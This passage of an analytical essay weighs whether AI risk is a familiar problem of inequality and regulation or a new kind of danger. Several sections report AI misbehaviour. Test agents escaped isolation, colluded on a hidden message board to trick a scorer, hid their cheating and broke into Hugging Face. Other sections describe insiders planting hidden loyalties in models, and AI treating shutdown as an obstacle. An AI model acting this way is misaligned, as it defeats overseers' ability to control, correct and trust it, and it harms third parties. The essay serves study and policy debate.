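The theory also doesn't explain why democracies spend so much on pensioners, who earn no wages and don't serve in armies. They do so largely because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old, so economic usefulness can't be the only source of leverage. But votes give people leverage only if the government accepts the result. At present, a president who cancelled an election would need the cooperation of thousands of officials and police officers, many of whom have retired parents, while machines in those jobs would have no such ties.

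### What oil states show

Several governments fund themselves from oil, though none has yet been able to do so from AI. Political scientists call the oil-funded ones rentier states, and use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to end up poorer or less free than others. The explanation is similar to the one for the intelligence curse, in that rulers who get their money from foreign buyers don't have to bargain with taxpayers.

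Life under such a ruler can be comfortable or miserable. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

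Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats share wealth with their people when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could find rebels early and fight them with drones. A ruler could also take back any concessions once the threat had passed.

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It found oil in the 1960s, remained a democracy, and put its surplus into a public fund that Butterick values at more than $2 trillion. Drago and Laine attribute this to good institutions that predated the oil, including a stable democracy since 1905 and a civil service with little corruption. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not. This evidence is more encouraging than Drago and Laine make it sound, at least for countries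 that are democracies when advanced AI arrives.

Butterick replies that even Norway suffered from its oil, with looser public finances and high dropout and unemployment rates. But democracies without oil have those problems too, and such problems are far less serious than the end of democracy.

A better reply is that the Norwegian state still needs its citizens. Oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures, and Norwegians staff the army, the police and the ministries. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income that its citizens didn't earn, but handling machines that could do nearly all its citizens' jobs would be much harder.

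Butterick points to Venezuela as a democracy that failed the test. It was a stable democracy from 1958 to the 1990s. After Hugo Chávez won the 1998 election, he spent oil money on popular social programmes, then used his popularity to end term limits and take control of the courts. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, established a dictatorship after oil prices fell in 2014. Oil money made the takeover easier, but it can't have made it inevitable, because Venezuela had also depended on oil during its four democratic decades.

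The comparison with oil probably understates the danger from AI in two ways. Oil replaces tax revenue, but AI could also replace workers, soldiers and officials. Oil also eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. However, a ruler who seizes an oil field controls the oil, whereas people can copy an AI model and run it elsewhere. How much that helps depends on who controls the chips and electricity needed to run it.

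### What pay and layoff figures can show

If workers are becoming less necessary, their share of income should fall, and in the United States it has. It reached 52.8% in the spring of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that this is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000.

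A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. The first measure covers businesses and includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people, while the second covers the whole economy and counts only employees, so the three-point difference between them does not show a fall in one quarter.

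The timing of the fall in labor's share of US income doesn't fit AI as the main cause. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was two decades before ChatGPT. AI may be speeding up the decline now, but we can't use these totals to separate its effect from those of trade, weaker unions or companies with more power to raise prices.

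A falling labour share also doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. If output doubles while labour's share drops from 60% to 45%, total pay rises by half. The theory of leverage is about workers' part in the economy, which would shrink even though they had more money.

Layoffs are a more direct sign, though not a very good one. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 job cuts that US employers announced in November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI. The report comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Using Challenger's data, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, or 21% of all cuts, and 214,218 since 2023.

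These are small numbers for a country where employers lay off or fire more than a million people in a normal month. They also vary widely, with November's figure more than sixteen times October's. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that total announced cuts in the first eleven months were 41% lower than a year earlier, and that unemployment was 4.1% in October. Insurers and makers of consumer products, not only technology companies, are now giving AI as a reason for cuts, which seems new.

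Employers choose which reason to give for job cuts, and "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "sales are weak". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support the claims. But the count could also be too low. If Drago and Laine are right that companies begin by not hiring junior staff, the early losses will be jobs that companies never advertised, which layoff reports don't include.

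None of these figures measures how much a government needs its citizens. To judge that, Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. If rich democracies start to depend on revenue from AI companies the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be significant evidence for the theory.

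### Losing influence little by little

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners of AI could lose control of events. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour. The need for labour is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Both protections weaken as AI takes over the work, even if nobody plans it.

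A business owner who insists on approving every important decision could lose customers to a competitor that moves faster by letting AI decide. The owner would then have to hand over the decisions too or go bankrupt. Ministries and armies face the same pressure from rival countries. Even if every AI system followed its instructions, the people giving those instructions would understand less and less of what they were approving.

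Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide the direction of the economy or the government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to stay alive. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food became unaffordable, and an automated state might have no reason to intervene. This is how the argument connects unemployment to possible extinction. The last step would require a great deal to go wrong, because governments would have to let their own citizens starve in a very rich economy.

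Parts of society that normally correct one another might also fail together. Companies that profit from automation could spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which would weaken the rules that limit automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore describes a danger with no obvious beginning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and no single defining event. Without a clear starting point, it would be hard to agree on when to act.

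Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, places this kind of danger within a wider distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive existential risk is the chance of one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative existential risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

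Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. People might have survived any one of these problems, but they can't cope with all of them at once.

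If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works on disinformation or surveillance is also working on existential risk, and much of the quarrel over distraction is based on a false choice. However, the scenario explains the collapse better than why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a crisis spreads but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from COVID-19.

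Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues all leave out resistance. In their accounts, each harm makes the next one worse and society slides towards disaster, but real people form unions, riot, pass laws and boycott products. Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank because they think it is about to fail. Fear of losing their jobs to AI could therefore set off a political upheaval long before the AI is good enough to take them.

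This is a strong objection to any forecast that treats disempowerment as the natural end of current trends. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a violent upheaval could also end democracy. Resistance also works best while rulers need the people resisting, so automation would weaken strikes and tax revolts, which are among the oldest remedies for concentrated power. Even if the problem is familiar, the familiar remedies may stop working. Butterick ends on the same point more hopefully, arguing that for now AI companies need us more than we need them.

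### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also take power quickly and on purpose. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this in 2025. Coups have always required a lot of cooperation. Officers have to join the plot, soldiers have to obey the officers, and civil servants have to keep working. Any of them can refuse or warn someone. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

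Davidson and his co-authors worry about three situations. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person, and the models could pass this loyalty on when they helped build their successors. An army that later bought those successors would then be relying on systems loyal to the insider. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else had.

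To prevent these situations, they recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also say outside experts should check models for hidden loyalties, and militaries should buy from several suppliers so that no company controls all of a military's systems. More people, including legislators, should know what the strongest systems can do and who is using them.

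Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and armies still consist mostly of people. The analysis describes what would become possible if governments gave soldiers' jobs to machines without adding safeguards. Such a coup wouldn't require mass unemployment or extreme inequality, because a defence minister with a loyal robot army could arrest the parliament even in a country where everyone had the same income.

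### Sharing the money and the ownership

Suppose the remedies for inequality succeed, and a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous income. This would prevent most of the poverty that job losses could cause, and it would make absolute disempowerment much less likely. But it wouldn't restore people's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that used to depend on its citizens' taxes would now be paying their living costs.

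Sharing the ownership should work better. Suppose every adult gets an equal share in all the AI companies and data centres that nobody can sell or take away. No small group could then buy the legislature, and people would have an income that didn't depend on the goodwill of a minister or a chief executive. This would remove much of the danger Butterick describes, since his argument is mainly about a few owners and everyone who depends on them.

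But a share is a legal claim, which has value only if courts and police enforce it. Someone who commanded an automated police force could quickly cancel everyone's shares. Reformers would also have to divide control over the police and the army, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of force. This division depends on constitutional design, which even countries with very equal incomes can get wrong.

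Even if a society shared wealth and power equally, its people could still lose power to AI. A company with a hundred million equal owners would still have competitors. Its owners could not follow decisions that AI makes every second, and they would probably vote as their AI advisers suggested. Nobody in this society would be poor or oppressed, but people might gradually lose the ability to change its direction.

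Misalignment would also remain, as it would under public ownership. Sharing control of the systems, and not just the profits, could even add some danger, because more people could misuse the systems and more developers might race one another. Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have powerful AI of their own, but they also want to protect the world against AI catastrophes, partly so that governments have less reason to centralise control.

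Greater equality would reduce the danger of a permanent oligarchy a good deal, the danger of a coup somewhat, and the danger of losing control of AI very little. It might help indirectly with the last danger, since citizens with secure incomes and real political power could more easily tell an AI company to stop.

A coup and a loss of control over AI would look similar to most people. In both cases, they would lose their influence over events and have no obvious way to regain it. Some of the defences are also the same. For example, a test that can detect a model's secret loyalty to a chief executive might also detect a goal that nobody meant to give it.

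However, better methods of making AI follow instructions would reduce the danger of people losing control of AI but could increase the danger from plotters, who need systems that obey them. To avoid this, developers would also have to make the systems refuse illegal orders.

A successful coup would also leave some humans in charge. They would need food and breathable air and would probably want people to rule over, so they would have little reason to kill everyone. Dictators also grow old, quarrel with their allies and sometimes lose wars. AI might remove some of these weaknesses, for example by enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler's death, and a tyranny that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe. But as long as humans were giving the orders, surviving opponents could try to persuade, bribe or overthrow them. They might have no way to do this to a misaligned superintelligence.

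A human attempt to seize power with AI could also lead to the AI seizing power itself. The plotters would have to give it weapons and authority quickly, and exclude the officials and engineers who normally check what it is doing. If the AI were only pretending to be loyal, the plotters would have removed the people most likely to stop it.

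## Checking whether the danger is a failure of regulation

Regulation is a large part of why airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors don't kill far more people. If AI is dangerous only because governments haven't yet learned to regulate it equally well, the danger is a familiar problem, though perhaps a hard one. Aviation is a useful comparison because flying was once very dangerous and is now very safe.

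### How flying became safe

In January 1954, a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, though nobody knew the cause. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up. British investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal split. Repeated flights had weakened the metal. Manufacturers have designed airliners to withstand such fatigue ever since.

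Regulation usually improves after an accident, when an inquiry finds the cause and a new rule makes the same accident less likely. This process requires wreckage to examine and people who survive long enough to use the findings. One accident may not be enough, as the second Comet crash shows.

New laws take longer than repairs. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, Congress took just under 26 months to pass the law that created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

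Even aviation regulation can fail badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The harm from Boeing's design decisions fell on passengers, which is an externality. Boeing also knew much more than anyone else about a new flight-control system, which the pilots' manual didn't mention. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, an arrangement close to regulatory capture. Enforcement was slow too. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the aeroplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020, just under 26 months after the first crash.

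All of these failures could occur with AI, and some already have. But few people would call the 737 MAX a new kind of danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use early aviation to make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the consequences. This ended when regulation made the companies bear them.

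### Making the company pay

The simplest way to make a company bear the cost of an accident is to let the victims sue. Some made-up numbers show why this works poorly for extinction. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and we value each life at $1 million. (American agencies use more than $10 million.) The expected harm is

0.001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 trillion a year

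The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Suppose a precaution costing $5 billion a year would halve the danger. It would prevent $4 trillion of expected harm but save the firm's owners only $0.5 billion. A firm that cared only about its owners' money wouldn't buy it. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't change this, since an extinction would leave no judges and nobody to sue.

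Liability works much better for smaller disasters:

| Deaths | Harm at $1 million each | Share the firm could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 346 | $346 million | 100% |
| 1 million | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 100 million | $100 trillion | 1% |
| 8 billion | $8,000 trillion | 0.0125% |

The 0.1% is the most doubtful number in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no real foundation, because we have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to calculate them from. They may be right, but the gap doesn't depend on that number. The firm bears at most one part in 8,000 of the harm whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a billion. The example therefore shows that the firm has too little reason to be careful if there is any risk at all, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

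Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that leave survivors, because insurers would inspect the firm and charge more if it was careless. It can't cover extinction, because a fair premium would be $8 trillion a year, eight times the firm's value, and the insurer wouldn't survive to pay the claim.

A government could instead fine firms for near misses, when it can still collect the money. Suppose near misses are a hundred times as common as the disaster, so the firm has a 10% chance of one each year. If the fine took everything the firm owned, its expected loss would be about $100 billion a year instead of $1 billion. The $5 billion precaution would then be well worth buying if it also halved the number of near misses. But the firm would also have a strong reason to hide them.

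Licensing avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster because the firm has to show that its product is safe before using it. If the licence required a yearly risk of extinction below one in a million, the expected harm would fall to $8 billion, a thousandth of the original figure. But nobody can currently tell an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. An aircraft manufacturer can support its safety claims with tests on parts and records of millions of flights, while officials licensing AI would have to judge by indirect signs.

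A ban requires less measurement, since officials need only decide that the risk is too high. It would close the gap for every firm that obeyed it, but it would also prevent whatever good the technology would have done, and a firm in another country might carry on.

### The case for ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. Such technologies can transform society, but they usually take decades to do so.

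They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and getting people to use them. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AI needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. If AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm, regulators will have time to learn from small accidents before large ones become possible.

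Finance offers an example of such learning. In May 2010, automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, before they mostly recovered. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to halt trading in any share whose price moved too fast. Although no official could react as quickly as the trading programs, the rule could take effect at their speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think careful companies often win. Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car developers they compare, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit social media turned out differently. It is hard to prove that a news feed harmed someone, so companies lost less by being careless, and regulators were slow to act.

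For catastrophic risks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives examples. Governments could help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures would work against human attackers as well as AI.

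Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has at least had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to licensing or banning AI because of a disputed extinction risk. But people can also reasonably object when a company exposes them to a danger they never agreed to, so the principle doesn't clearly favour the company.

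Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could tell us whether it is. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally and stole them, they argue, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar machine with important decisions. They describe deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can test for, partly with the help of other AI.

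They allow for some exceptions. Their essay doesn't cover military AI, and they concede that a company could become so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it". They would deal with that risk by preventing any company from becoming that powerful.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. A more specific problem is that, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise their work before using AI to do harm. A misaligned AI system wouldn't have to wait either. The slow adoption that limits how quickly AI can replace accountants may therefore not stop it from breaking into computers sooner.

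Their confidence in institutions has also declined. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay calls the American government's resilience efforts underwhelming and blames vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. It warns that unless policymakers invest heavily in resilience, they will end up with more burdensome and less effective measures.

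Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out the current version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests of open-ended research. They still think human organisations will set the pace of change, but they now say that institutions "need serious reforms" and that resilience, the most neglected defence, "must become central".

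This claim is weaker than the one the familiar-problem side needs. Ordinary institutions could be enough after serious reform and still not be enough now. If AI develops faster than the reforms, people will have to rely on institutions that haven't been fully reformed.

### Chances to stop

Another argument for relying on existing institutions is that people could stop a dangerous AI at the checkpoints that Richards and his co-authors described in Noema. Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a formal argument with five checkpoints:

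- People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
- They decide whether to let it near weapons of mass destruction.
- They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The argument's main premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they reach. If so, they can prevent the disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the argument more briefly, saying that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

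Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets instead of asking for resources, and break into a weapons system instead of waiting for access. It could copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. People might also be unwilling to switch it off if power grids and banks depended on it.

Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence. If a machine far exceeds people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it will get past defences that rely on people outwitting it. The checkpoints could still stop a less capable system, and people might learn from its failure. So the reply is strongest if AI goes from manageable to superintelligent quickly or without anyone noticing.

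The first checkpoint is more promising because people would still be in charge. But they would have to recognise they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. AI models have often gained abilities their developers didn't predict. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it. The formal argument shows only that people could stop in time, and a regulator has to make sure they do.

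### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small test of both positions. OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, in environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had got past the controls and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

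Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most often they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They tried many times to disguise their cheating, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

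Kapoor and Narayanan's side can point out that the damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI responded much as an airline would, by strengthening its isolation, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The agents had no plan to harm humanity and still needed OpenAI's computers, so the incident is poor evidence that a takeover would succeed.

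The hacking fits less well with the idea that trouble comes mainly after companies put AI to use. It happened during a test, and a model that OpenAI used only internally did most of it. The robot in the paperclip example fails its test harmlessly and goes back for redesign, but these agents harmed another company while failing their test.

The incident is also relevant to the checkpoints. Nobody decided to let the agents into Hugging Face, so Swoboda and colleagues were right that a system might take access without waiting to be given it, and this system was well short of superintelligence. There was time to intervene, since OpenAI later said that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. But people can use such an opportunity only if they are watching and recognise what they see.

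The inquiry that followed was weaker than an air crash investigation. METR's access depended on an agreement with OpenAI, which limited it to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It could not assess whether the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. The investigation was still valuable, since METR took no payment and Greenblatt praised OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

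METR has since asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes inquiries that could take weeks or months and would give outside researchers deep access. The researchers would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the developer's remedies fixed the cause. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted Congress or another legislature to require "NTSB-level access" after serious incidents, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. This requires no new technology, so in this case the familiar remedy of regulation is missing.

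### Whether the law arrives in time

On 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This repeats the externality argument and suggests that existing law can apply to AI agents without a special legal theory for machines.

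The penalties are less impressive. California wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court found that each entity committed one violation per incident, the penalties for 80 incidents would be at most $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is challenging. A court order to change those practices would probably matter more than the fines.

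The complaint adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If that is correct, outsiders could not learn from at least 53 of them. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, so others can learn from mistakes that did no damage. Prosecutors and researchers need the same information about AI, but the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to withhold it.

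OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That argument may help OpenAI in court, but it is a good reason to have rules for the whole industry. A group of other states had already demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in, as Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

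On 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, the European Commission gained powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a test like OpenAI's. If that argument succeeded, the EU might have no power over an experiment from which an unreleased model escaped.

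Governments can also move quickly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and the company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed and the models were still on computers the company controlled. The order was also the kind of unilateral government action that Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid.

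Late regulation does little harm when a court can put things right afterwards. Hugging Face could repair its systems, and OpenAI still exists to obey a court order. Delay matters more if the next failure could be much worse. Amodei has proposed starting with transparency laws, then using what they reveal to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. Congress took about 26 months to respond to each of the two aviation disasters, even after the public had seen the wreckage. If Amodei's forecast is right, there may not be time at that pace to pass transparency laws and learn from them even once.

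### Whether accidents lead to lasting bans

Some people hope that a frightening accident would persuade governments to do more than adjust the rules. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that preventing small AI accidents could be a mistake, because it makes the public complacent. They suggest allowing accidents to happen and using them to win support for a permanent ban on research into dangerous AI.

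Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that this is ethical, since it would mean letting people suffer serious harm for a ban that might never come. They also doubt that it would work. After a small accident, companies could say they had found and fixed a glitch, and after a huge one it might be too late. There might also be no warning if a dangerous system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

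So far, the Hugging Face break-in fits the first of these possibilities. OpenAI promised better safeguards, and California is asking a court to change the company's practices, not to stop it from building advanced AI. One of the METR and Redwood investigators was more alarmed, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

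Accidents have sometimes led to bans. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and their government closed its remaining reactors. Germany had agreed to phase out nuclear power, then gave its reactors more time in 2010. It reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed the last ones in 2023. France and China kept building reactors throughout. Germany's ban still makes Germans somewhat safer from reactor accidents. A ban on superintelligence in one country would protect its citizens much less, because a takeover that began elsewhere could still kill them.

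Sterri and Skjelbred put more hope in unemployment. If AI replaced workers quickly worldwide, they argue, labour movements could demand a global ban on advanced AI research, and companies could hardly dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. They admit that rapid job losses could also bring authoritarians to power or make war more likely. The plan is risky, and because it relies on people's concern for their jobs, they might allow the research again once they had new ones.

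### If AI regulation worked as well as aviation regulation

Suppose governments fix all the ordinary failures. Companies need a licence to test powerful systems as well as to sell them. They report every near miss, and investigators with legal powers examine the serious ones. Heavy fines give companies a financial reason to take precautions, and officials don't let them certify themselves. This would remove a lot of danger. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much less likely, and if agents did start helping one another cheat, someone would probably notice within two months.

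Regulating AI internationally would be harder than regulating aviation. Airlines want to land in other countries, so those countries can turn away carriers that ignore safety standards. A company could build a superintelligence without needing that kind of access, so its own government would have to enforce the rules, and that government might be hoping the company beats a foreign rival.

The regulator would also need to know how to tell whether a system is safe. Investigators could put a Comet in a tank and see where it split, and the same physics would apply to the next fuselage. There is no comparable test for what an AI system would do if it had the chance to escape human control. California's complaint cites research published by OpenAI in November that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A government could forbid companies by law to build AI with dangerous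 goals, but its inspectors could not tell whether a company had complied.

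## What would make losing control of AI a different kind of risk

If all the reforms discussed so far worked, a single public laboratory would develop the world's most advanced AI without pressure from investors or rivals. Everyone would share the income, and honest inspectors could stop any experiment. The laboratory could still lose control of a superintelligence, even one built after a long public debate, because its engineers would not know how to give the system the goals they intended or how to check that they had succeeded.

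People who think this remaining danger is different in kind usually give some or all of these reasons:

- An AI system could plan around the measures people took against it.
- Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe, even with good intentions.
- There might be no second attempt.
- The disaster need not benefit any group of people.
- Everyone would be at risk, wherever they lived.

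A risk is different in kind if known political remedies would not remove it, whether or not anything like it has happened before. Smallpox was an ancient disease, but no reform of companies or parliaments could have replaced a vaccine. The sudden fall in share prices in May 2010 was not different in this sense. It had no close precedent, but regulators dealt with it through an ordinary rule about halting trades.

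A historical parallel for AI does not show that the old remedies would work. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with a lot of help from AI, collects parallels for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong, including colonial conquest, invasive species and cancer. The parallels are meant to make the danger more believable. They would be reassuring only if the victims had known how to protect themselves, and the Aztecs and Incas did not.

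### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The most forceful case for a distinct risk is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI. They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die* quotes their thesis, which covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. If they are right, the risk does not depend on who owns the system or why they built it.

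MIRI's *The Problem* describes modern AI systems as "grown". Instead of writing a system's behaviour line by line, engineers choose a learning procedure, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well. The procedure rewards behaviour, so it can't distinguish a system with the intended goal from one with a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them rough guides, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to good food until people invented junk food.

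MIRI then argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects will behave as if it has goals. Stockfish, the top chess program, finds another plan when an opponent blocks its first, even though it has no feelings about winning. An AI that ran a year-long project would need the same persistence. It would treat an attempt to retrain it or switch it off as another obstacle, so the persistence that made it useful would also make it hard to stop.

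The last part of the argument is that AI could become far more capable than people. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating every human in three days, and MIRI sees no reason for general AI to stop improving when it reaches our level. If a far more capable system needed the same land, energy and materials as people, it would win any conflict over those resources.

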